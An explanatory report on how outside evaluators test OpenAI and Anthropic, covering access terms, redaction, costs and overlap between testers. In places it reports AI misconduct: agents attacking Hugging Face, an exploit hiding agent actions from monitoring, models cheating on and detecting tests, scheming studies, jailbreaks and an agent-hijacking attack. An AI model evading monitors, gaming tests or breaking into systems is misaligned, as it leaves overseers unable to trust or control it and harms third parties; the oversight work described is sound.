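# Coordination among external evaluators and auditors working on one AI developer

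## Who tests a frontier AI developer, and on what terms

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds some of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both companies test their own models and let outsiders test them too. At first, outsiders got access to a single model before its release. In 2026, they began to get desks, company devices and a view into internal systems.

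An external evaluator is an organisation outside the developer that tests its models or safeguards. An external auditor checks the developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using evidence that the public cannot see. Several organisations do some of each, and people in the field use the two terms loosely. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", which appears to accept either. In a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it promised under the accord to accept "independent assessments of our safety controls". Neither statement specifies how much the outsider must be allowed to see or what it may publish.

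### What outsiders examine

A capability test measures what a model can do on hard tasks. In November 2024, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes released their first joint evaluation, which tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model completed 90% of the non-expert cyber tasks and 36% of the apprentice-level ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*. Such figures measure a model's skill, but not whether a malicious user could get access to it.

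That requires a safeguard test, which probes a model's refusals, the filters on its output, and the monitoring of its activity. The same joint evaluation included such a test. The testers tried jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering a request its developer meant it to refuse, and some of them worked. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a later test in which the US institute, by then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI found two security flaws and at first thought them useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the full attack succeeded about half the time.

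Capability tests and safeguard tests often need different versions of the same model. A model that refuses every question about viruses shows a tester very little of what it knows about them. So outside groups in cybersecurity and biology tested GPT-5 both with and without its safety mitigations, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Other tests concern a model's inclinations more than its skill. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (the covert pursuit of a goal the developer does not share). Its *Scheming research* lists that work among its contributions to system cards, the documents developers publish with their models, which often summarise outside results.

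An audit of practices examines the company, checking whether it does what it claims and whether its evidence supports its conclusions. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has done the most work of this type. METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report drew on existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic report on the risk that a model might automate AI research. It issued a first version of its review and then an updated one, and expected Anthropic to revise the report's public text. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers provided access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information on how they used and monitored AI in their own work. METR plans to repeat this exercise periodically, whether or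 not a company has a model to release.

Most of this work is so far closer to expert review than to auditing, because there are few stated standards to audit against. OpenAI used such a review in 2025 for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, which it worried a malicious actor could retrain for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI did that retraining itself, since few outsiders had the infrastructure, and asked external assessors to criticise its method. It changed the procedure in response to their criticism, but nobody outside OpenAI repeated the experiment.

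The organisations that do this work are funded in different ways. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, are nonprofits. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, is a company, and so is Faculty, the AI business of the consulting group Accenture. Government institutes such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute test under voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that no payment depends on the result, but some assessors decline. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessment, though it takes model access and tokens (free computing on the developer's models). It can afford to refuse payment, having reported in August 2026 about $71 million in new commitments over six months.

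### Contracts before the autumn of 2026

Access terms are the contract conditions that set what an evaluator may see and for how long, whom it may question, and what it may publish. The evaluator and developer usually argue most about redaction, the removal of confidential material from the evaluator's report at the developer's request.

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with evaluators, and the terms are strict. The evaluator must submit any publication to OpenAI for written approval. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement itself, so an evaluator would apparently have needed permission even to tell readers the terms it had worked under. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it points to reports by METR, Apollo and the security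 company Irregular that were published after such a review.

In an embedded assessment, outside staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems. OpenAI tried one between 21 July and 11 August 2026. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices and could consult internal code, documents and some technical staff. Their findings included an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two organisations could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

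By then outside testing had become a public issue. In July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his. Reuters reported in October that, in negotiations over the details, both companies had at first sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets.

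### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own question and its own terms.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the fullest account of its terms. It will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment evaluations catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure of success without doing the task). The pilot lasts six weeks from early December. Transluce's staff will work on site with a handful of models, including at least one used only inside OpenAI, and may read raw chains of thought, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer. They will also see selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier runs, and safety-case documents. OpenAI will decide whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused.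 OpenAI must approve each embedded staff member. It covers the cost of computing, devices and workspace but does not otherwise pay Transluce.

Apollo's engagement is longer, at four months, and involves six people. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the four claims OpenAI has asked Apollo to assess: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will see relevant code and datasets, records of reinforcement learning (training by reward) and intermediate versions of models, which it may query. OpenAI can withhold material for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but it has agreed not to hide data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo may speak only with employees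 OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

METR has more freedom within its remit. It will choose its own priorities and experiments as it looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. It can sample checkpoints (versions of the model saved at different points in training), transcripts from training and evaluation, and monitoring records, all from that one run. OpenAI and METR have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, of the monitoring system, to follow up on the summer's exercise.

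Goodfire will embed researchers who analyse the insides of models during training, for monitoring, debugging and alignment. OpenAI names its own researchers as the primary audience for this work, but Goodfire will also publish findings along the way. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", which seems fair. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down, which could be evidence for or against Goodfire's independence. The best guide to Goodfire's and Apollo's pay is OpenAI's general policy of offering compensation to every assessor.

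Under the terms the evaluators have set out, OpenAI has no veto over their conclusions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives Transluce editorial control and lets OpenAI request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo will publish two reports under similar rules, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups can tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, an improvement on the 2025 contracts.

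But each agreement gives OpenAI final or near-final say over whether a class of information can be published. Transluce may not publish any results on internal-only models. Apollo may publish what it learned in conversation with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so. The ban on results about internal-only models seems more serious, since nobody outside can test those models later. Transluce's complete findings will still reach the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

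### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had announced its arrangement a month earlier, on 15 October. It sorts evaluators by how much they may see, and the right to publish grows with access. A Reuters story that NDTV carried describes the levels:

- Evaluators in the first tier conduct narrowly scoped investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact, and they may challenge the redactions in public.
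- The third tier gives employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the second.

METR is in the third tier. Six of its employees have company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

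SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a published pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic has said it would consider widening SecureBio's access and publication rights after this review.

The partnership with Accenture dates from 18 September, before the tiers existed. Faculty leads the work, which includes testing and red-teaming models (attacking them to find weaknesses), alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) described embedded evaluators in general as having access "comparable to an employee's". A month later Anthropic said that its partnerships other than METR's, presumably including Accenture's, were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Each side expects to invest at least $1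 billion in building capacity over five years. Anthropic's own list of what evaluators need includes financial independence from the developer, and a joint programme on that scale is in tension with this, whichever side pays the other.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how far AI is speeding up the company's research and concludes that its models are improving about twice as fast as a year before. METR worked on the report for some 11 weeks, with internal data and staff interviews. The report is not a product of the third tier. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that the work began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The report's terms also gave Anthropic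 more freedom to redact than the third tier's terms do. It discloses at the start that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely, say that redactions had occurred, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them by arguing that an exact account of the speedup would be commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster. His argument is reasonable and may be right, but the redactions meant that readers had to take the central finding largely on METR's word. Only a report from the embedded team can show whether "narrowly defined" redactions will let readers see much more.

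### The engagements side by side

| Engagement | Question | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Could models covertly subvert their developer, and would safeguards detect it? | Agreed models, periods and claims; code, training records, checkpoints; authorised staff only | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions; staff conversations need attestation or independent proof |
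| METR at OpenAI | What misbehaviour occurred in the largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI says that reports will follow |
| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks, unpaid) | Do OpenAI's alignment evaluations catch bad behaviour? | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected evaluations and transcripts | Editorial control; OpenAI may request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
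| Goodfire at OpenAI | What do model internals reveal during training? | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform | Findings as work proceeds; OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR at Anthropic, third tier (six people) | What are the risks, incidents and practices? | Roughly that of internal risk teams; no architecture, customer data or privileged material | No approval needed; narrow redactions, open to public challenge |
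| Anthropic's second tier | Set for each evaluator | More information than in the first tier | No approval needed; redactions open to public challenge |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, first tier | Is the chemical and biological chapter of the risk report sound? | Narrow scope | Anthropic must approve |
| Accenture (Faculty) at Anthropic | Models, alignment and safeguards | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |

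A developer's reputation for openness is a poor guide to any single engagement. Anthropic looks more open if one compares only the top rows of each programme, but that advantage does not hold throughout. SecureBio, unlike Transluce, needs permission to publish. OpenAI lists source code among the resources it opens to assessors, while Anthropic does not share model architecture even with METR.

### Is it employee-like access?

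OpenAI's critics judge its pilot against Altman's promise, and by that standard it fails. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow in scope and that only two of the four seem really able to talk to employees. She argues that interviews are useful because employees tell outsiders about things the outsiders have failed to ask about. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation.

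In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responded that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak with employees who are not yet on the list, and that a process exists for getting official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

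Standards are lacking, as Anthropic had also said in September. But that is a weak defense for OpenAI, because Altman's promise set its own standard, the access an employee has, and Anthropic gave METR close to that without waiting for a standard. The claim that the pilot is a first step is stronger, because OpenAI and Transluce intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, although they have not settled the details. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise, but he is glad of the pilot and the choice of assessors. Outside experts have raised the more basic objection that both companies pick their own examiners.

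Transluce's six-week engagement runs into January 2027, so its findings cannot settle the argument before then. The engagements overlap in subject, but their terms have little in common. At OpenAI, Apollo will look for subversion that training may have encouraged, METR will search one large training run for misbehaviour, Transluce will assess the tests meant to catch deception, and Goodfire will monitor the model's internals during training. METR is also working in Anthropic's offices. Each group has negotiated its own terms for what it may see and disclose. How does running such engagements side by side at one developer affect the cost of the work, which risks are examined by two groups or by none, and what anyone can learn from the combined results?

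## What each extra evaluator costs

Arranging for an extra evaluator has transaction costs: the contract, the security checks, the accounts and devices, and the time employees spend answering questions. Running the tests takes computing and expert labour, and waiting for the results may delay a release. Every outsider with access to confidential material also gives thieves another person to steal it from.

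Different parties bear these costs. The developer bears most of the transaction cost, although an evaluator with a few dozen staff may find its share of the negotiations a greater burden. Each contract splits the cost of testing differently. According to Transluce, OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing but not its salaries. Anthropic has said it will fund Accenture's work directly, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), an article by the American broadcaster CNBC that Formosa Deportiva reprinted. A delay reduces the developer's revenue and makes its customers wait. A leak could expose the developer's trade secrets, and it would also harm the public if it showed how to get around a model's safeguards.

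### Setting up the work

No developer appears to have published how many staff-days it spends arranging outside evaluations. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, has described its members' practices at length and writes that fully replicating a developer's tests imposes "real costs" in time and computing, but it gives no amounts.

A simple model can still show when several evaluators should share one set-up. Suppose each evaluator costs the developer F staff-days to set up alone. A shared set-up, with one contract template, one security review and one system of accounts, costs S staff-days once and then f for each evaluator that uses it. With n evaluators, separate arrangements cost nF and the shared one costs S + nf, so sharing pays when

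n > S / (F − f)

In a hypothetical example, if F is 30, f is 10 and S is 60, the two arrangements break even at three evaluators, where each takes 90 staff-days. With six evaluators, separate arrangements take 180 staff-days and the shared one takes 120.

The saving shrinks quickly if each evaluator needs much that the others don't. If f is 20 instead of 10, the break-even point rises to six evaluators. Evaluators' needs could easily differ this much at OpenAI, where Apollo needs training records and Goodfire needs access to the model's internals. S may also be larger than it looks, because someone has to get several organisations and their lawyers to accept one template. The calculation also counts only the developer's time. An evaluator that works with several developers has to negotiate with each of them, as METR presumably did for its Frontier Risk Report. METR's *Progress Report* (2026)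 lists four companies that gave access to their most capable internal models for that report: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

Developers can also save set-up time by keeping the same terms from one assessment to the next. METR's *Updates* lists six pieces of work on Anthropic alone between March and November 2026: four reviews of risk reports, a pre-release test and an exercise in attacking the company's monitoring systems. Suppose six evaluators each carry out four assessments a year. Setting up every assessment afresh takes the developer 720 staff-days. Using a shared template, but still needing f for each assessment, takes 300. Signing a separate year-long contract with each evaluator takes 180. On these invented numbers, year-long contracts save more time than a shared template, and using both would reduce the total to 120.

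Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a step in this direction. The company compares it to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But a permanent team takes up employees' time for as long as it stays. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. For its study of the company's research, METR also polled employees informally on Slack, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

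### Running the tests

Testing budgets are easier to find, mainly because nonprofits publish their grants and fundraising targets. METR sought around $5 million for each of three workstreams in 2026 (capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring) in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025). Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress and builds benchmarks, lists $600,000 for computing alone in July 2026 among the grants in *Funders*. RAND (2024), a policy research organisation, announced about $38 million for itself and METR to develop tests and run them on each new generation of frontier models. Each sum covers a whole programme of work, so none shows the price of a single evaluation.

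Tests are getting more expensive as models improve. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that larger security benchmarks use so much computing that their cost is becoming prohibitive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, Canal would have to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where each can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the price. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the tests. One developer told Canal that its model could find new vulnerabilities itself using the open internet, which would cost less than buying them.

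An additional evaluator can avoid some costs by using existing open-source software. METR has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations in the cloud, and the UK institute has released Inspect, its testing framework. The new evaluator still needs its own computing and experts.

Expert labour seems cheap compared with the vulnerabilities. METR has advertised salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Insider reporting cited in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* At that rate, a researcher would earn about $29,000 in three weeks.

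But evaluators can't yet hand much of this work to AI. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research examined the attack on Hugging Face. They used AI models to analyse what the agents had done, but the agents' own reasoning often swayed the analysis. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models have also started to cheat more on tests and to detect when they are being tested. Somebody therefore has to check whether a model that passed a test did so genuinely.

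The labour involved varies enormously from one engagement to another:

| Engagement | People | Time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring (published March 2026) | One | Three weeks |
| METR and Redwood's test of OpenAI's monitoring (summer 2026) | Two | Three weeks |
| METR and Redwood's Hugging Face investigation (July and August 2026) | Three | A few days in OpenAI's offices |
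| Apollo's engagement at OpenAI (announced November 2026) | Six | Four months |

If Apollo's six people work full time, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with three for METR's researcher at Anthropic. One evaluator on Apollo's scale could easily take more of a developer's time than five on the scale of the monitoring tests, so the number of evaluators is a poor measure of the burden.

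### Waiting for the results

Some testers told Axios that they get far less time with a model before its release than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the UK's AI Security Institute wrote after its first year of work, lists how long its tests take. The lightest are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. Standard tests, which add manual work, take one to two weeks. The most intensive, with full expert red-teaming, can take several weeks.

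Testers who get a few days can therefore run the lightest tests but will struggle to check and write up the results before the release. The estimates are old and may now be too low, since some tests have become much longer. In METR and Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark, for example, models recreate programs, a task that would take a human weeks.

Adding evaluators doesn't have to make the developer wait longer. Four groups that each need a week will take one week in total if they work at the same time, and four if they work one after another. But Axios reports that testers often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can use it. Each extra evaluator then slows down the others. The developer can solve this by raising the cap, but that takes computing power it would rather use for something else.

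The White House caused the clearest recent delay. Hashim's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* recounts that in June 2026 it told OpenAI not to release GPT-5.6 to the public yet. Altman told his staff that he hoped for a general release a couple of weeks after a restricted preview. The officials were mainly concerned about cyber risk, but Axios reported that they also wanted time to finish their own testing framework. METR is unlikely to have delayed the release, since it published the summary of its pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol at about the same time.

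Private evaluators cannot stop a release, so the developer can go ahead on the planned date even if their tests are unfinished. Late tests therefore delay the release only if the developer chooses to wait. If it doesn't, the evaluator loses testing time and the public gets a less thorough report.

Some evaluators would rather avoid the conflict by testing earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a smart misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests, so public release is a poor time to start testing. METR likewise thinks that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than assessments of one model at its release. Such work can run for months without delaying a product, as the engagements at OpenAI are meant to do. But it requires much deeper access, so part of the burden shifts from delay to set-up and security.

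### Security

Attackers target evaluators too. In an August security update, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems and tried to reach internal data through an entry point METR had accidentally exposed. They failed, and METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. It still treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

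The developer's risk of a leak grows with the number of organisations that hold its secrets. If each of six evaluators had an independent 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 11%. The 2% is invented, and the actual risk depends on what each evaluator holds. A group that queries a model through a filtered connection has far less worth stealing than one that keeps transcripts from unreleased models on its own servers.

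The Frontier Model Forum says evaluators must show they can protect confidential material before they receive any. This puts much of the burden on evaluators and favours organisations that already have those protections. The other option is to keep the material in the developer's building, as OpenAI did in its summer exercise. This reduces the risk of a leak but takes an escort's time.

Developers may also worry about what their own employees tell outsiders. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. If the two are right, each additional evaluator also gives the developer more employee communication to monitor.

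### Do many evaluators overburden a developer?

This argument supports having fewer evaluators only if each one takes up a lot of the developer's time, the total grows with the number of evaluators, and the developer cannot spare that time. Dropping evaluators must also be a better remedy than the alternatives.

An embedded team probably takes a lot of time, at least at first, because nobody has settled what such a team should see or how it should report. Andrew Freedman expects companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to find it "really difficult" to work this out on their own. His policy nonprofit, Fathom, wants governments to license evaluators, so he has an interest in saying this, but the months of negotiation in 2026 suggest he is right. Testing a model through an ordinary connection should take much less time.

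The total time surely grows with each added evaluator, but not necessarily in proportion. In the illustrative model, a shared set-up cuts the time for each additional evaluator from 30 days to 10, and year-long contracts cut the time for repeat work.

The claim that the developer can't spare the time is the weakest. Six separate set-ups at 30 staff-days each take 180 staff-days, less than one employee's working year. Even ten times that would be a year's full-time work for about eight people, and OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars.

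The developer's best reply is that the work falls on a few specialists. An evaluator needs help from the engineer who built the monitoring system or the researcher who ran the training, and a company can't quickly hire someone else with the same knowledge. If 20 such people had to share 1,800 days of this work a year, each would lose 90 days, more than a third of their working time. That would seriously burden the safety and security teams, who have other urgent work. So the complaint could be true of those teams even though the company as a whole can easily spare the time. Outsiders can't tell whether it is true until a developer publishes how much time its staff spend working with external evaluators.

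Even that would not mean the developer should have fewer evaluators. It could offer longer contracts, write better documentation, or hire dedicated staff to deal with evaluators. Developers have the money to pay for these remedies.

Evaluators tend to see access as the tighter limit. Chan points out that companies give access voluntarily, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side", and he attributes the short testing windows and restricted connections to this. The Hugging Face investigation supports his account. The agents had been breaking through systems for about two months, but OpenAI limited the investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face and allowed the three researchers into its offices for only a few days. METR had argued in late July, about a month before its report on the attack, that outside investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse training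 data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

Evaluators have an interest in asking for more access, just as developers have an interest in stressing the burden of providing it. The evaluators' case is better documented because their days on site and the limits on scope are public, while the developers' staff-days are not. Evaluators most want access to training data and internal models, which is probably also the access that takes developers the most work to arrange and protect.

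### Are there enough evaluators?

More access would help only if evaluators had the staff to use it. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, told Business Insider that the organisation was struggling to hire enough researchers and that the problem was talent rather than money. In an undated forum post under the name elizabethbarnes, she also called team growth METR's central constraint, but said that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because AI companies pay so much. The second account is probably more complete, since an evaluator with enough money can outbid some of its rivals for staff.

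METR received $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, according to CNBC. Donors may pay out the commitments over several years, but METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. If it had 50 and paid each the top advertised salary, its payroll would be about $25 million a year, and the new commitments would cover nearly three years of it. METR also has to pay for security and some computing, but money seems unlikely to be its main constraint. Smaller evaluators may be in a different position.

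The Frontier Model Forum agrees that few people combine skill in testing AI with deep knowledge of a field such as biology. Its own members contribute to the shortage. Hashim describes how developers have been hiring the outside experts best placed to criticise them, and notes that an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times a typical professor's salary. His examples are economists and philosophers, but METR competes with the same companies for technical researchers. He adds that the chance to see frontier AI from the inside may tempt people even more than the pay. Embedded work could help evaluators recruit, because they can now offer some of that access without a job at the developer.

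Other evaluators have grown faster. Vals AI, a for-profit company, grew from eight to roughly 30 employees during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round. But it builds benchmarks that measure how well models do the work of particular industries, and people who can build those can't necessarily investigate whether a model is deceiving its developer.

Until the autumn of 2026, lack of access probably limited scrutiny of the biggest developers more than lack of staff did. That could well reverse in 2027. The six researchers METR has placed at Anthropic are already more than a tenth of METR's staff, and METR has also agreed to examine OpenAI's largest training run. If Google and Meta made similar offers, METR would have to hire quickly or give up other work. A new evaluator would ease the staff shortage only if it brought in people who were not already doing this work. If it hired its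 staff from METR or Apollo, the developer would have to set up another evaluator and the public would get little extra scrutiny.

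## Duplication, replication and gaps in coverage

An extra evaluator is worth having if it finds something the others would have missed or gives people good reason to trust their findings. Repeating the others' work is wasteful if nobody learns anything from it. Even when a developer has many evaluators, there may be risks that none of them examines.

Duplication is repeating a test without gaining useful information. Replication is repeating a test independently, which shows whether the first result was sound. A coverage gap is a risk or system that no evaluator examines.

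Duplication and replication both involve two teams running similar tests and often reporting similar numbers, but a replication could change a decision. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes half of a set of hacking tasks, and one evaluator measures 48%. A second test would be a replication, because it might well measure 52% and the developer would then have to add the safeguards. If the first evaluator had measured 10%, a second test would be duplication, because it would almost certainly leave the decision unchanged, unless there was reason to think the original test was broken. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), outside assessors who repeat a developer's tests mostly choose results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

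This question has to be asked before the second result arrives. A replication that confirms the first result doesn't change the decision, but it is still useful because it might have contradicted that result.

Almost any repeat evaluation could conceivably change a decision, so whether it is worth doing depends on how likely it is to do so and how much the decision matters. A repeat with a 5% chance of reversing a decision is well worth three weeks of a researcher's time if the decision is whether to release a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not if it is which of two benchmark scores to print.

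Whether a test is duplication also depends on whose decisions it could inform. Governments, customers and other evaluators make decisions too, so outside tests are not all duplication even when a developer has settled on a release date and ignores every result. These groups may also care who ran the test. Someone who distrusts an evaluator paid by the developer may believe the same result from one that takes no payment.

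### Hard cases

A team that repeats its own benchmark run with the same settings learns only how much the model's answers vary between runs. A different team repeating the benchmark can learn more. The Frontier Model Forum reports that outsiders who follow a developer's documented procedure may find errors in the original set-up, biased scoring, or results that shift with small changes to the prompt.

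Two teams that run the same benchmark both inherit its faults. If its questions measure textbook microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon, the second team will reproduce an irrelevant score. Both results also depend on which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. For a model that passes about half of 100 tasks, this source alone gives a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and rerunning the same tasks does not reduce it. Adding another 100 tasks of the same kind would reduce it to about 3.5 points, so a fresh set is often more useful than a rerun.

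Evaluators who ask the same question with different methods are less likely to share a fault, so their agreement should raise confidence more than a rerun of the same test would. Disagreement is harder to interpret. One evaluator may have found something the other missed, or they may have measured slightly different things or scored the same behaviour by different rules. Until somebody works out which, the decision-maker has two results and no obvious way to choose between them, though this is still better than having one wrong result that nobody questions.

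Evaluators may also apply the same method to a later checkpoint. If one evaluator finds a model harmless in March and another finds it dangerous in May, the first may have made a mistake, or two months of training may have changed the model. Checking the March result requires the March model or something very close to it, which the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges is often difficult to arrange. Anyone deciding whether to release the May model should test that version, and can use the March result as a baseline. A May test therefore rarely duplicates the earlier work, but it is a poor way to replicate the March result. An evaluator with access to both versions could test both to distinguish between the two explanations.

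Reviewing someone else's test differs from both duplicating and replicating it. The assessors who criticised OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss did not duplicate the company's work, because they got it to change its method. They did not replicate the work either, because a reviewer working from documents cannot catch a mistake that arises only when the test runs.

### Estimating what both testers missed

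When two testers search for flaws separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many flaws neither has found. The method comes from biology. A biologist catches n₁ animals, marks them and releases them. Later she catches n₂ animals and sees that m of them carry a mark. If the second catch is a fair sample of the population, the marked share of that catch should equal the marked share of the whole population, N. So m/n₂ = n₁/N, which gives the Lincoln–Petersen estimate:

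N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose tester A finds 20 flaws in a model's safeguards, tester B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. B found half of the flaws that A found, which suggests that B finds about half of all flaws. Since B found 15, there should be about 30 in total. Together the testers have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five remain undiscovered.

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces the method's use in software to 1972, when an engineer named Mills proposed planting known defects in a program and counting how many the testers found. Planted defects turned out to be easier to find than natural ones, which made testers seem more effective than they were. A year later, Basin used two testers instead and treated the defects the first one found as the marked animals. By the early 1990s,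 researchers were applying the idea to software inspections, in which several people read the same document for defects and must then decide whether to read it again.

The estimate is too low when testers search in similar ways. Suppose B uses many of the same prompts as A and so finds 13 of the flaws A found, instead of 10. The estimated total falls to 23. The testers have found 22 flaws between them, so only one seems to remain, even though the model has as many flaws as before.

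This can happen even when testers work independently, if some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 20 easy flaws, each of which a tester finds with probability 0.9, and 40 hard ones, each found with probability 0.1. Two independent testers will each find about 22 flaws and will share between 16 and 17, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 29, when the true total is 60 and the testers have missed more than half.

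Briand and colleagues checked how large such errors are in practice. They used records of inspections in which software professionals at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center had read requirements documents with 15 to 29 known defects. They drew different groups of inspectors from these records and compared the estimates for each group with the true number of defects. The estimates were generally too low, and no formula was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. Even the formula they recommend, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, typically gave estimates 27% too low with three inspectors.

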